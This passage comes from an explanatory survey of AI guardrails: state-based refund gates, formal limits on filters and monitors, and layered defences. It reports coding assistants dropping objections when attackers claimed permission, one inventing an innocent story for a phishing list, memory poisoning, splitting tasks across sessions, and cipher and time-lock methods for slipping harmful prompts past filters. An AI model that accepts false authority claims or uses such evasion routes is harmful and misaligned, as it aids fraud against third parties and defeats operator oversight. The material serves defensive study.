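Nobody has to write this permitted set by hand, because it follows from the consequences of each action.

In the shopping experiment, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, so the relevant margin was the budget minus the final total. One cart held seven items costing $469.89, and the agent could remove only five. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. This left items costing $16.99, $34.00, $101.99 and $209.99, with two removals remaining. Removing the two most expensive would still leave a total of $50.99. The third removal therefore made failure unavoidable, although each removal seemed to help because it lowered the total. The model finished at $118.98.

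Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate Q from text descriptions by acting in a simulator and observing the results. It got seven of eight starting carts under budget. GPT-4o also got seven without special training, and three Llama models got four or five, but eight carts are too few for a firm comparison.

The driving experiment gives better evidence. ReGuard steered a simulated car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs, using only text descriptions of its surroundings. A similar guardrail given the car's exact position reached 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 39.5%.

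The researchers then let three Llama models drive and had ReGuard intervene only when it predicted danger. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with a classifier that stopped the run when it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had fewer failures, but only because it could end the simulation, which isn't an option for a real car at speed. Adding a separate recovery system to the classifier helped little, because its warnings often came too late for the car to steer away.

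ReGuard also makes mistakes, since it only estimates Q. It recognized just 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, so it often overestimated its ability to recover. It was also less effective when it could only give advice, reducing failures from 67.8% to 57.1% with a simulated driver who followed only urgent warnings. Training such a guardrail requires a simulator that reliably shows the harm an action leads to, and many jobs that agents do have no such simulator.

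## How per-state governance fails

The airline's refund guardrail works only if its record of the session is accurate, every refund passes through it, and its rules are correct. Attackers can exploit a gap in any of these, and ordinary mistakes can create one.

### Forged state

Suppose the airline lets the model determine whether a passenger has approval for a refund. A passenger falsely types that a supervisor approved $1,500 by phone. If the model accepts the claim, the software records the approval and then, following its rules exactly, allows the refund.

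Attackers often make claims of this kind, and models often accept them. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, analyzes prompt logs that attackers accidentally exposed while using coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers mostly said that they owned the target, had permission, or were taking part in a hacking competition, without any elaborate disguise. The models often complied without asking for proof.

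One operator used a model to run a system that emailed "account updates" to huge lists of addresses. The model objected that many recipients had no account, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his site, the model dropped its objection. It also made up an innocent explanation for the list names, which suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

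Keeping the record outside the conversation does not help if the user can write to it. A fraud operator in the Talos logs wrote into his assistant's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every later session began with the false approval.

The logs come from attackers who carelessly exposed them, so we can't tell from them how often such claims succeed overall. They also mostly concern models' own refusals, not guardrails that track state. But the airline's guardrail fails in the same way when the model can update the record, because the model accepts a claim of authority. A better model would still have trouble with such claims. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

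If the airline checks authority outside the model, the passenger's claim has no effect. The check also catches agents that exceed their authority without being attacked. In customer service tests, LeanGuard stopped 572 unauthorized tool calls. Sankar and colleagues report that 338 of these would have changed something without the customer's confirmation.

An attacker then needs a real login or a harm that requires no authority. Axios reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts. In a separate set of tests, 289 attacks still succeeded against LeanGuard, although it allowed no call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from what the agent said. In 26 of the travel cases, the attacker tried to collect payment details. The airline's refund states would not stop its assistant from asking a passenger to type her card number into the chat.

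The airline also has to be careful when it records a customer's approval from a conversation. In the LeanGuard customer service tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. In one case, it left out a limit the customer had put on the payment. A real button that shows the amount avoids this particular error.

### Rules that a model loses track of

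If a passenger agrees to a refund and then changes her mind, software that stores her confirmation can delete it. If the conversation is the only record, the model has to treat her later message as cancelling the earlier one.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested small models on this kind of task, using formatting rules that software can check exactly, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. In scripted conversations of four to eight turns, the user added, changed and withdrew rules, and sometimes asked about something unrelated in between. It measured how often a reply broke a current rule and how often it still followed one that the user had withdrawn or replaced. The second measure left out rules that replies often satisfy by chance.

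Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B broke 11% of the current rules on the first turn and 35% on the eighth. Asking it to write out its current rules before each answer raised the overall share it broke from 21% to 41%, and its list was completely correct only 0.3% of the time.

Varshney and Yadav next trained the model to write out the rules and answer accordingly, keeping only practice answers that passed every check. On familiar kinds of rule, its list of rules was now exactly right 92% of the time, but it followed withdrawn rules about twice as often as before. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the correct answer in each of a set of pairs, most of which contrasted an answer that followed a withdrawn rule with one that did not. The table gives results for 300 conversations in which a third of the kinds of rule were new to the model.

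| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Current rules broken | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.1% | 13.0% |
| Trained to track the rules | 14.7% | 24.6% |
| Also trained against following withdrawn rules | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| No training, but given a correct list of current rules | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| No training, but given current rules and a "do not follow" list of withdrawn ones | 12.9% | 38.0% |

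The second row shows that a model can identify that a rule no longer applies and still follow it. In the last row, mentioning a withdrawn rule, even to forbid it, made the small model much more likely to follow it, which is a risk for developers who enforce state through the prompt. Even with a perfect list of current rules, the untrained model got through only 39% of conversations without an error.

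The final stage also helped a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, which followed 23.0% of withdrawn rules before training and 14.4% after. But the trained Llama model's score on a general test of following instructions fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.

These rates are a poor estimate of how a leading model would handle a canceled refund. Both models are small, and Varshney and Yadav note that stronger models may rarely return to withdrawn rules. A formatting rule also matters much less than a passenger's consent. But the airline has little reason to take the risk, since deleting a confirmation from a database is simple and reliable.

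### Actions that never reach the check

If the airline's assistant can run programs, a jailbroken assistant could schedule a program to contact the payment system overnight. The refund guardrail wouldn't check this action, because it checks only calls to the refund tool.

The guardscope software from Toyoda and colleagues measures how much a guardrail misses in this way. It runs a fixed script of 15 actions through a real agent program, with no language model involved, so that every run attempts the same things. The guardrail logs its decisions, while a separate sensor in the operating system's kernel records what actually happened. By comparing the two records, guardscope sorts the actions into three groups:

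- **Checked:** the guardrail made a decision about the action.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without a decision.
- **Prevented:** something other than the guardrail's rules, such as a network block, stopped the action.

Each run starts only after the guardrail has refused a test action it should refuse. Otherwise, a guardrail that was still loading would appear to have missed everything.

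The researchers tested several real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which they used as a gateway between the agent and its tools. They also tested the permission system built into an agent program called Pi, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel. The middle column below comes from their analysis of the 15 paths by which an agent can act, and counts only paths that the guardrail can check in any setup. The test script used only four of those paths.

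| Position of the guardrail | Paths it can check, out of 15 | Result of the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Checked only calls to remote tools |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Checked calls to both kinds of tool |
| Agent's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Checked 7 of 15 actions |
| Kernel | 13 | Checked 7 of 15 actions |

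The permission system and gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the script but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. ActPlane checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls, because it had no hook (a point where it can intercept an action) that covered them. Between them, the three systems checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not test them in combination.

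A kernel guardrail cannot replace the one at the refund tool because it detects which file a program opens or which address it contacts, but not which tool or session the action belongs to. It therefore cannot check whether the right passenger confirmed a refund. The airline could instead block every connection to the payment system except those from its refund service, and check the passenger's state in that service. In the guardscope tests, a network block of this kind stopped both direct connections in the script, and kernel sensor data confirmed this.

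Narrow coverage is probably common, because gateways were the largest group among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified. It matters less for an assistant with four fixed tools and no way to run programs, which lacks most of the 15 paths, than for a coding agent, which has many of them. The measurements cover only whether a guardrail checked an action, and a guardrail with bad rules can check an action and wrongly allow it.

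### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the airline's assistant may give one $50 voucher per account to a passenger whose flight was late. A fraudster with bookings on late flights under 40 accounts can collect 40 × $50 = $2,000 without breaking the rule. The guardrail keeps a correct record for each account, but no record shows that the accounts belong to one person.

The airline could count vouchers per payment card. The fraudster would then need 40 cards, but a family that shares a card would get only one voucher. A daily limit on the total would cap the loss however many accounts he has, but he could use it up before honest passengers asked for their vouchers.

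The same thing can happen within one account if no rule tracks the total. The telecom company in the LeanGuard tests limited how much extra data a customer could buy overall. The researchers' formal rules left out this limit, so LeanGuard could approve each purchase correctly while the total exceeded it.

Cisco Talos found that attackers already spread risky tasks over several sessions and files, and Axios reports that some started a new session partway through a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes an attack toolkit called Hephaestus that ran campaigns unattended. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents, so that no agent had the full objective and no task looked like a complete attack.

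A guardrail that starts a new record with each session cannot connect these pieces. For example, Conf-Guard's score for detecting a developing jailbreak covers only one conversation, so an attacker can reset it by starting a new one. Some tools now look for harmful sequences directly. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, reports that Cisco has released a rule language for attacks that emerge only from a series of individually harmless actions. Such rules still depend on knowing which actions belong together. Experiments by Sun and colleagues, which split tasks among unlinked accounts, show how much an attacker gains when a service cannot link the actions.

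Refusals can also reveal useful information to an attacker. Toyoda and colleagues cite research on an attack that extracts information from an agent's denied actions. If the airline's assistant replies that a booking belongs to another passenger, a stranger learns that the booking exists. A vague refusal reveals less, but it also makes it harder for an honest passenger to correct a mistake.

### Wrong, missing and multiplying rules

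A guardrail can have a perfect record and full coverage and still enforce a bad rule. Suppose the airline allows refunds only to the original payment card. This stops a thief from redirecting the money, but it denies a refund to a passenger whose card account has closed.

Such gaps are hard to find because the number of situations grows quickly. If a decision depends on n yes-or-no facts, there are up to

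2ⁿ states.

For a refund, the facts might be whether the passenger has logged in, owns the booking, has a refundable ticket, has already flown, has seen the quote, has confirmed it, has already received a refund, and is under investigation for fraud. These eight facts give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If the assistant has 14 tools, the airline has to make 256 × 14 = 3,584 decisions, one for each tool in each combination. Two more facts raise this to 14,336. Some combinations cannot occur, but the order of events may also matter, and eight events can happen in 8! = 40,320 orders.

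Developers set these verdicts with general rules. A rule that requires a login before any refund settles half of the 256 combinations. Sankar and colleagues covered the 14 tools of their test airline with 14 rules in 288 lines of code. The number of rules can therefore stay manageable even as the number of states grows rapidly. Reviewing the rules is harder, because a person can read each one but cannot examine every situation in which several apply. Airline rules also seem unusually complicated. They averaged about 21 lines each, compared with about six for the online shop in the same tests.

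LeanGuard made errors in both directions. In the version with hints, a judge model flagged 97 calls that LeanGuard had allowed, and no LeanGuard rule addressed the issue in 34 of them. Some of these 34 calls, such as transferring a customer to a human too early, revealed real gaps in the rules. Others, such as handling a customer's requests in an unexpected order, did not break the company's policy.

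In the other direction, a shop rule stricter than the company's own policy stopped 158 calls, and a fault in handling prices stopped 72 more. A single missing permission can do much more damage. In the separate tests with attackers, agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without a guardrail. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first intervened by stopping the agent from registering a patient. The proof that LeanGuard applies its rules correctly could not reveal any of these errors.

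### How little jailbreak testing there has been

Researchers have attacked content filters far more than state-based guardrails. Anthropic's testers sent about 1.7 million queries to four versions of its classifiers, and outside groups have built automated attacks against them. For monitors that apply explicit policies to an agent's actions, Toyoda and colleagues found only one published test with an adaptive attacker. That test used a single attack template against a system called Progent on a prompt injection benchmark, and the defense held. A defense that fails against half of all templates would still pass a test with one random template half the time.

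Other tests fill only part of the gap. The LeanGuard tests used thousands of attacks, but these came from an existing benchmark and weren't designed to get around LeanGuard. Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard with an automated attacker, but Conf-Guard's scores come largely from jailbreak classifiers, so the results are better evidence about filters than about guardrails with a trusted record.

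The lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that state-based guardrails are secure. Many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues studied also seemed secure until someone adapted attacks to them. State-based guardrails are likely to fail in the same way when a language model decides whether the state has changed, because an attacker can keep rewording a false claim until the model accepts it.

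The comparison is less useful when ordinary code checks a record the user cannot write to. An attacker gains nothing by rewording a refund request if the code refuses every version until the passenger has logged in and confirmed. A test of the airline's guardrail should therefore include attempts to take over an account, trick a passenger into pressing the confirmation button, reach the payment system by another path, and spread claims over many accounts. Standard jailbreak tests cover almost none of these attacks because they mainly vary the prompt and judge the reply.

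## What can and cannot be guaranteed

Testing can reveal gaps in a guardrail, but it can't prove there are none. A mathematical proof sometimes can, depending on the rule the guardrail has to enforce. Amer and colleagues worked out which rules allow perfect enforcement, both for guardrails that read a model's output and for those that watch its actions.

### Decidable policies

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any output, always finish, and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it.

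A rule against unmatched brackets is decidable. A program reads the text from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The brackets match if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

Suppose the airline forbids its assistant to write any program that would delete the bookings database. The assistant could write a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the database if it finds one. To determine whether this program breaks the rule, a guardrail would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

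No algorithm can correctly tell whether any given program is harmful. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then deletes the database. The new program is harmful if and only if M finishes, so an algorithm that recognized every harmful program could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it, so the airline's policy is undecidable even though it is precise.

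### Guards that read the output

Amer and colleagues use "guard" for a program that reads each output and blocks or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. It is easy to be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything. Their main theorem concerns exact guards:

If a model can emit every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

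If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run the algorithm that decides it. To prove the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists, and use it to decide the policy:

1. Take any string w.
2. Go through all combinations of prompts and random seeds until one makes the model output w. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
3. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
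4. The guard blocks w if and only if w is forbidden, so its verdict settles the question.

An undecidable policy can't have an exact guard, even if the guard is a very capable language model. Any guard for such a policy makes infinitely many errors, because a finite number could be fixed with a list of corrections. A sound guard, which never passes a forbidden output, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Randomness doesn't help, since a randomized guard is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

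For the airline's policy, it is enough that the model can write all the programs in the halting argument, even if it can't emit every string.

Amer and colleagues also show that if the forbidden set is infinite, no algorithm can determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. This rules out a universal tool for certifying guards, but not a proof that a particular guard is sound.

### Monitors that watch actions

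A monitor can enforce a rule exactly by waiting until a program attempts a harmful action, such as deleting the database, and stopping it then. It prevents every deletion and never stops a program that doesn't attempt one. This works even for programs that no guard can reliably judge in advance. It requires that someone has specified the harmful actions, and that the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time.

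A monitor loses this advantage when delivering a text is itself the violation. Suppose the assistant emails a program to a passenger, who runs it at home. The monitor can stop the email, but it first has to determine whether the program violates the policy. If the policy on programs is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly. If the airline instead runs the program on its own computers, a monitor there can stop the harmful action itself.

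### Which real policies fall on each side

| Guardrail and policy | Is exact enforcement possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter: no phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search the text for each phrase |
| Content filter: no false statement of arithmetic | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a complete list of the true statements |
| Content filter: no program that would delete data | Not in general | The halting problem |
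| Content filter: no help with weapons | The theorem doesn't settle it | The policy doesn't define a precise set |
| Scope restriction: only replies from a menu or forms that fit a grammar | Yes | A program can check the form |
| Scope restriction: only programs that sort a list correctly | Not in general | The verdict depends on what the program does |
| Per-state governance: no refund before login and confirmation | Yes | A monitor can check the record and stop the refund |
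| Per-state governance: after login, email only harmless programs | Not in general | The violation is the delivery of a text |

The weapons policy is the most important one to interpret correctly. Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about harmful instructions, but it assumes an imaginary recipient who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They state that it is not a theorem about persuasion. For real people, the difficulty is that nobody has defined exactly which texts count as help.

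Narrowing what the model may output can make an undecidable policy manageable. If a person checks 64 replies and the software blocks all others, the guard is sound, although it blocks infinitely many acceptable replies. A developer can also accept only programs whose maximum number of steps software can calculate from their text. A guard can then run each program in isolation and observe what it does.

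However, blocking more is not always safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a cautious security tool might withhold the unfamiliar method someone needs to recognize a vulnerability.

A much broader claim appeared in June 2026, when Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. NIST says the proof builds on Gödel's work and applies to conventional security models. Taken literally, the press version is too broad, because no prompt can add a 65th reply to a 64-reply menu that ordinary software enforces. The claim is more plausible for rules that a model has to interpret and follow.

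### Length limits and average errors

Real models stop at a length limit, so they can't emit every string. Their possible outputs form a finite set, every finite set is decidable, and an exact guard therefore exists. But it may exist only as an enormous table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possible replies of 1,000 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. The limit removes the proof that an exact guard is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone build one.

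The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so an imperfect filter can still be very useful. Suppose a finite list covers 99.9% of the outputs that users normally receive. A guard that passed only the permitted outputs on the list would block every forbidden output and would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time, provided someone had classified the list correctly.

A low average error in ordinary use gives little protection against someone who looks for the exceptions. Let α be the share of uses by an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per use is at least

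α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of demanding that a system "never" produce some kind of content.

### McCann's argument against behavioral governance

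McCann, whose employer, Mashin, has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that content filters and similar checks cannot reliably control what AI systems do, and that only a different architecture can. The argument's three premises are not equally strong.

McCann draws two boundaries, one around everything a system can do and one around everything its guardrails cover. A rule about something the system can't do is "theater". An action the system can take but the guardrails don't cover is a risk. For example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing email for sensitive data, so the agent puts the data into a web address and sends it out through the browser.

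This is a useful way to look for gaps, and the guardscope tests found similar gaps in real products. But McCann gives no data for the claim that the boundaries almost never coincide. For an assistant with four fixed tools, a developer can bring the boundaries close together.

McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the paths by which a system can act, the chance of at least one uncovered action in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This assumes that the path for each action is chosen independently at random. The real risk could be lower, because an agent may never use an uncovered path, or higher, because an attacker who knows of one can use it on the first attempt.

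The next premise is Rice's theorem (1953), which states that any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. This rules out a tool that can read any program and always determine whether it will break a given policy.

McCann goes too far in extending the conclusion to content filters. A filter checks one finite text. Whether that text contains a passenger's address depends on the text itself, so the filter doesn't have to predict what else the model might write. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when the text is a program, or instructions that someone will carry out like one, and the policy concerns the effects of carrying it out.

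McCann accepts that filters avoid the problem raised by Rice's theorem because they check outputs one at a time. The paper argues that they fail because nobody can formally define terms such as "harmful" for ordinary language, and attackers exploit the gaps in any approximation. This is a good reason to expect errors, but it comes from experience with language and jailbreaks, not from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't prevent exact monitoring, because a monitor can wait for each action before checking it.

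The last premise is that developers can avoid the problem by separating computation from effect. A program only describes actions in structured requests, and a single gate allows each request only if it has the necessary permission, regardless of how the program produced it. That check is decidable, so the premise holds. Checking a model's tool calls outside the model applies the same principle. McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems, including a proof that every action a program can express in the system passes through the gate.

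The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of a permitted request, and McCann calls gates and content filters complementary. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a developer who wants certainty about actions should control them at a gate, which is narrower than its conclusion. McCann acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding, because their code can act without going through a gate.

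### Encoded and combined outputs

A filter may be unable to judge even a short text if the meaning depends on what the reader can decode. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that encrypted instructions for a crime are as harmful as the originals in the hands of someone with the key. If a user can get the model to apply any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which one, then any harmless reply, such as "Your flight leaves at 9:15", could be a forbidden text in code. A filter that checks only the reply can't rule this out, so it must either block everything or pass everything.

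This holds even for outputs of limited length. An exact guard exists for such outputs when the set of forbidden strings is fixed, but here the set depends on what the reader knows.

The attack is much harder in practice. An attacker who doesn't know the forbidden answer can't design a code that turns it into a flight announcement. The attacker has to use a general cipher, and a filter can block its output, which usually looks like gibberish. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the instructions for the cipher. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

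The risk is still real. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) got GPT-4 Turbo to return unsafe answers in encrypted form that other models didn't recognize as harmful.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on encryption, concerns "mosaic prompts", their term for harmless requests that together accomplish a forbidden task. Sun and colleagues later tested attacks of this kind. Checking each output separately can't prevent them, whether the check examines meaning or form.

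In the most extreme case, the model is permitted only two replies, and the attacker has it use them as 0 and 1 to spell out a forbidden text. A system with only one possible reply would reveal nothing this way, but it would also be useless.

This attack requires a model that follows the coding instructions reliably and an input check that lets them through. Restricting the user to a menu of requests prevents the attack. If the model also gives the same reply to the same request every time, a table of replies can replace it, and a person can check every entry. Ordinary mosaic attacks are also limited, because the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but the letters don't help someone who doesn't know their order.

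### Filters with less computing power than the model

An exact filter might exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a filter much faster than the model can miss harmful prompts that the model can interpret.

Their method relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of work. In the classic design, the puzzle consists of a number r and a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

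solution = r^(2^t) mod n.

Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The puzzle's creator knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 becomes 1,024 mod 24 = 16, so the creator needs four squarings instead of ten. Both methods give the answer 16. With a realistic n and a t of one billion, the creator needs a few thousand steps instead of a billion.

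The attack on the filter has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker feeds them to a program that writes ordinary prompts, in place of its random choices, so the result looks like an ordinary prompt.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.
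4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. Its last step needs an unusual model, which Ball and colleagues construct while acknowledging that its behavior may be contrived. According to *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, the theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks. The limit on filters matters most to a regulator or customer who can't examine the model and has to rely on a filter around it.

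Filters are normally faster than the models they filter because, as Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. A filter that powerful would also raise the same safety problem as the model.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) also proves that an output filter, even one with more computing power than the model, can miss harm that emerges only after whoever uses the output does still more computation. In the paper's small experiments on existing filters, a simple cipher raised the share of jailbreak prompts that passed Llama Guard 2 from 34% to 88%.

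The theorems of Ball and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, because a much smaller filter may work well for a particular model that its developer trained honestly. The theorems also cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they neither rule out a probe on the model's activations, such as Anthropic's, nor show that it is secure.

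### The arithmetic of layers

Developers often combine several imperfect guardrails. Suppose three guardrails each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

If all three guardrails miss the same attacks, 5% of attacks get through, and two of the guardrails add nothing. Most real combinations probably fall between this case and independent failures. For example, if the second guardrail misses half of what gets past the first, and the third misses 80% of what remains, the share that gets through is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2%, which is 160 times the figure for independent failures.

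False positives accumulate because any one guardrail can block an exchange. If three guardrails each wrongly block 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If they all make the same mistakes, they block only 1%. Guardrails that differ therefore tend to catch more attacks but also to block more harmless exchanges. Each guardrail also takes time. McCann calculates that a 10-millisecond check per action adds ten seconds to a task of 1,000 actions.

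An adaptive attacker undermines the assumption of independence. The 5% figures are averages over a set of attacks, but the attacker can search for prompts that all three guardrails miss. Guardrails trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same prompts.

An attacker can gain by persisting even if the failures are independent. A 0.0125% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 71% chance of at least one success over 10,000 independent attempts, and the British institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries.

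The attacker gains still more if a refusal reveals which guardrail blocked the prompt. With a 5% chance of passing each guardrail, he needs an average of 20 attempts per guardrail. If he can get past them one at a time without losing his earlier progress, he needs about 60 attempts for three guardrails. If he learns only whether the whole system blocked him and keeps trying new prompts, he needs an average of 1/0.000125 = 8,000 attempts. An operator should therefore return the same refusal whichever guardrail blocked the prompt.

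Combining guardrails that depend on different information also helps. A disguise that gets a message past the airline's content filter doesn't affect a refund gate that checks a login record. But multiplying miss rates is valid only for guardrails that could each stop the same harm. The refund gate can't catch insults, so adding it doesn't change the miss rate for them.
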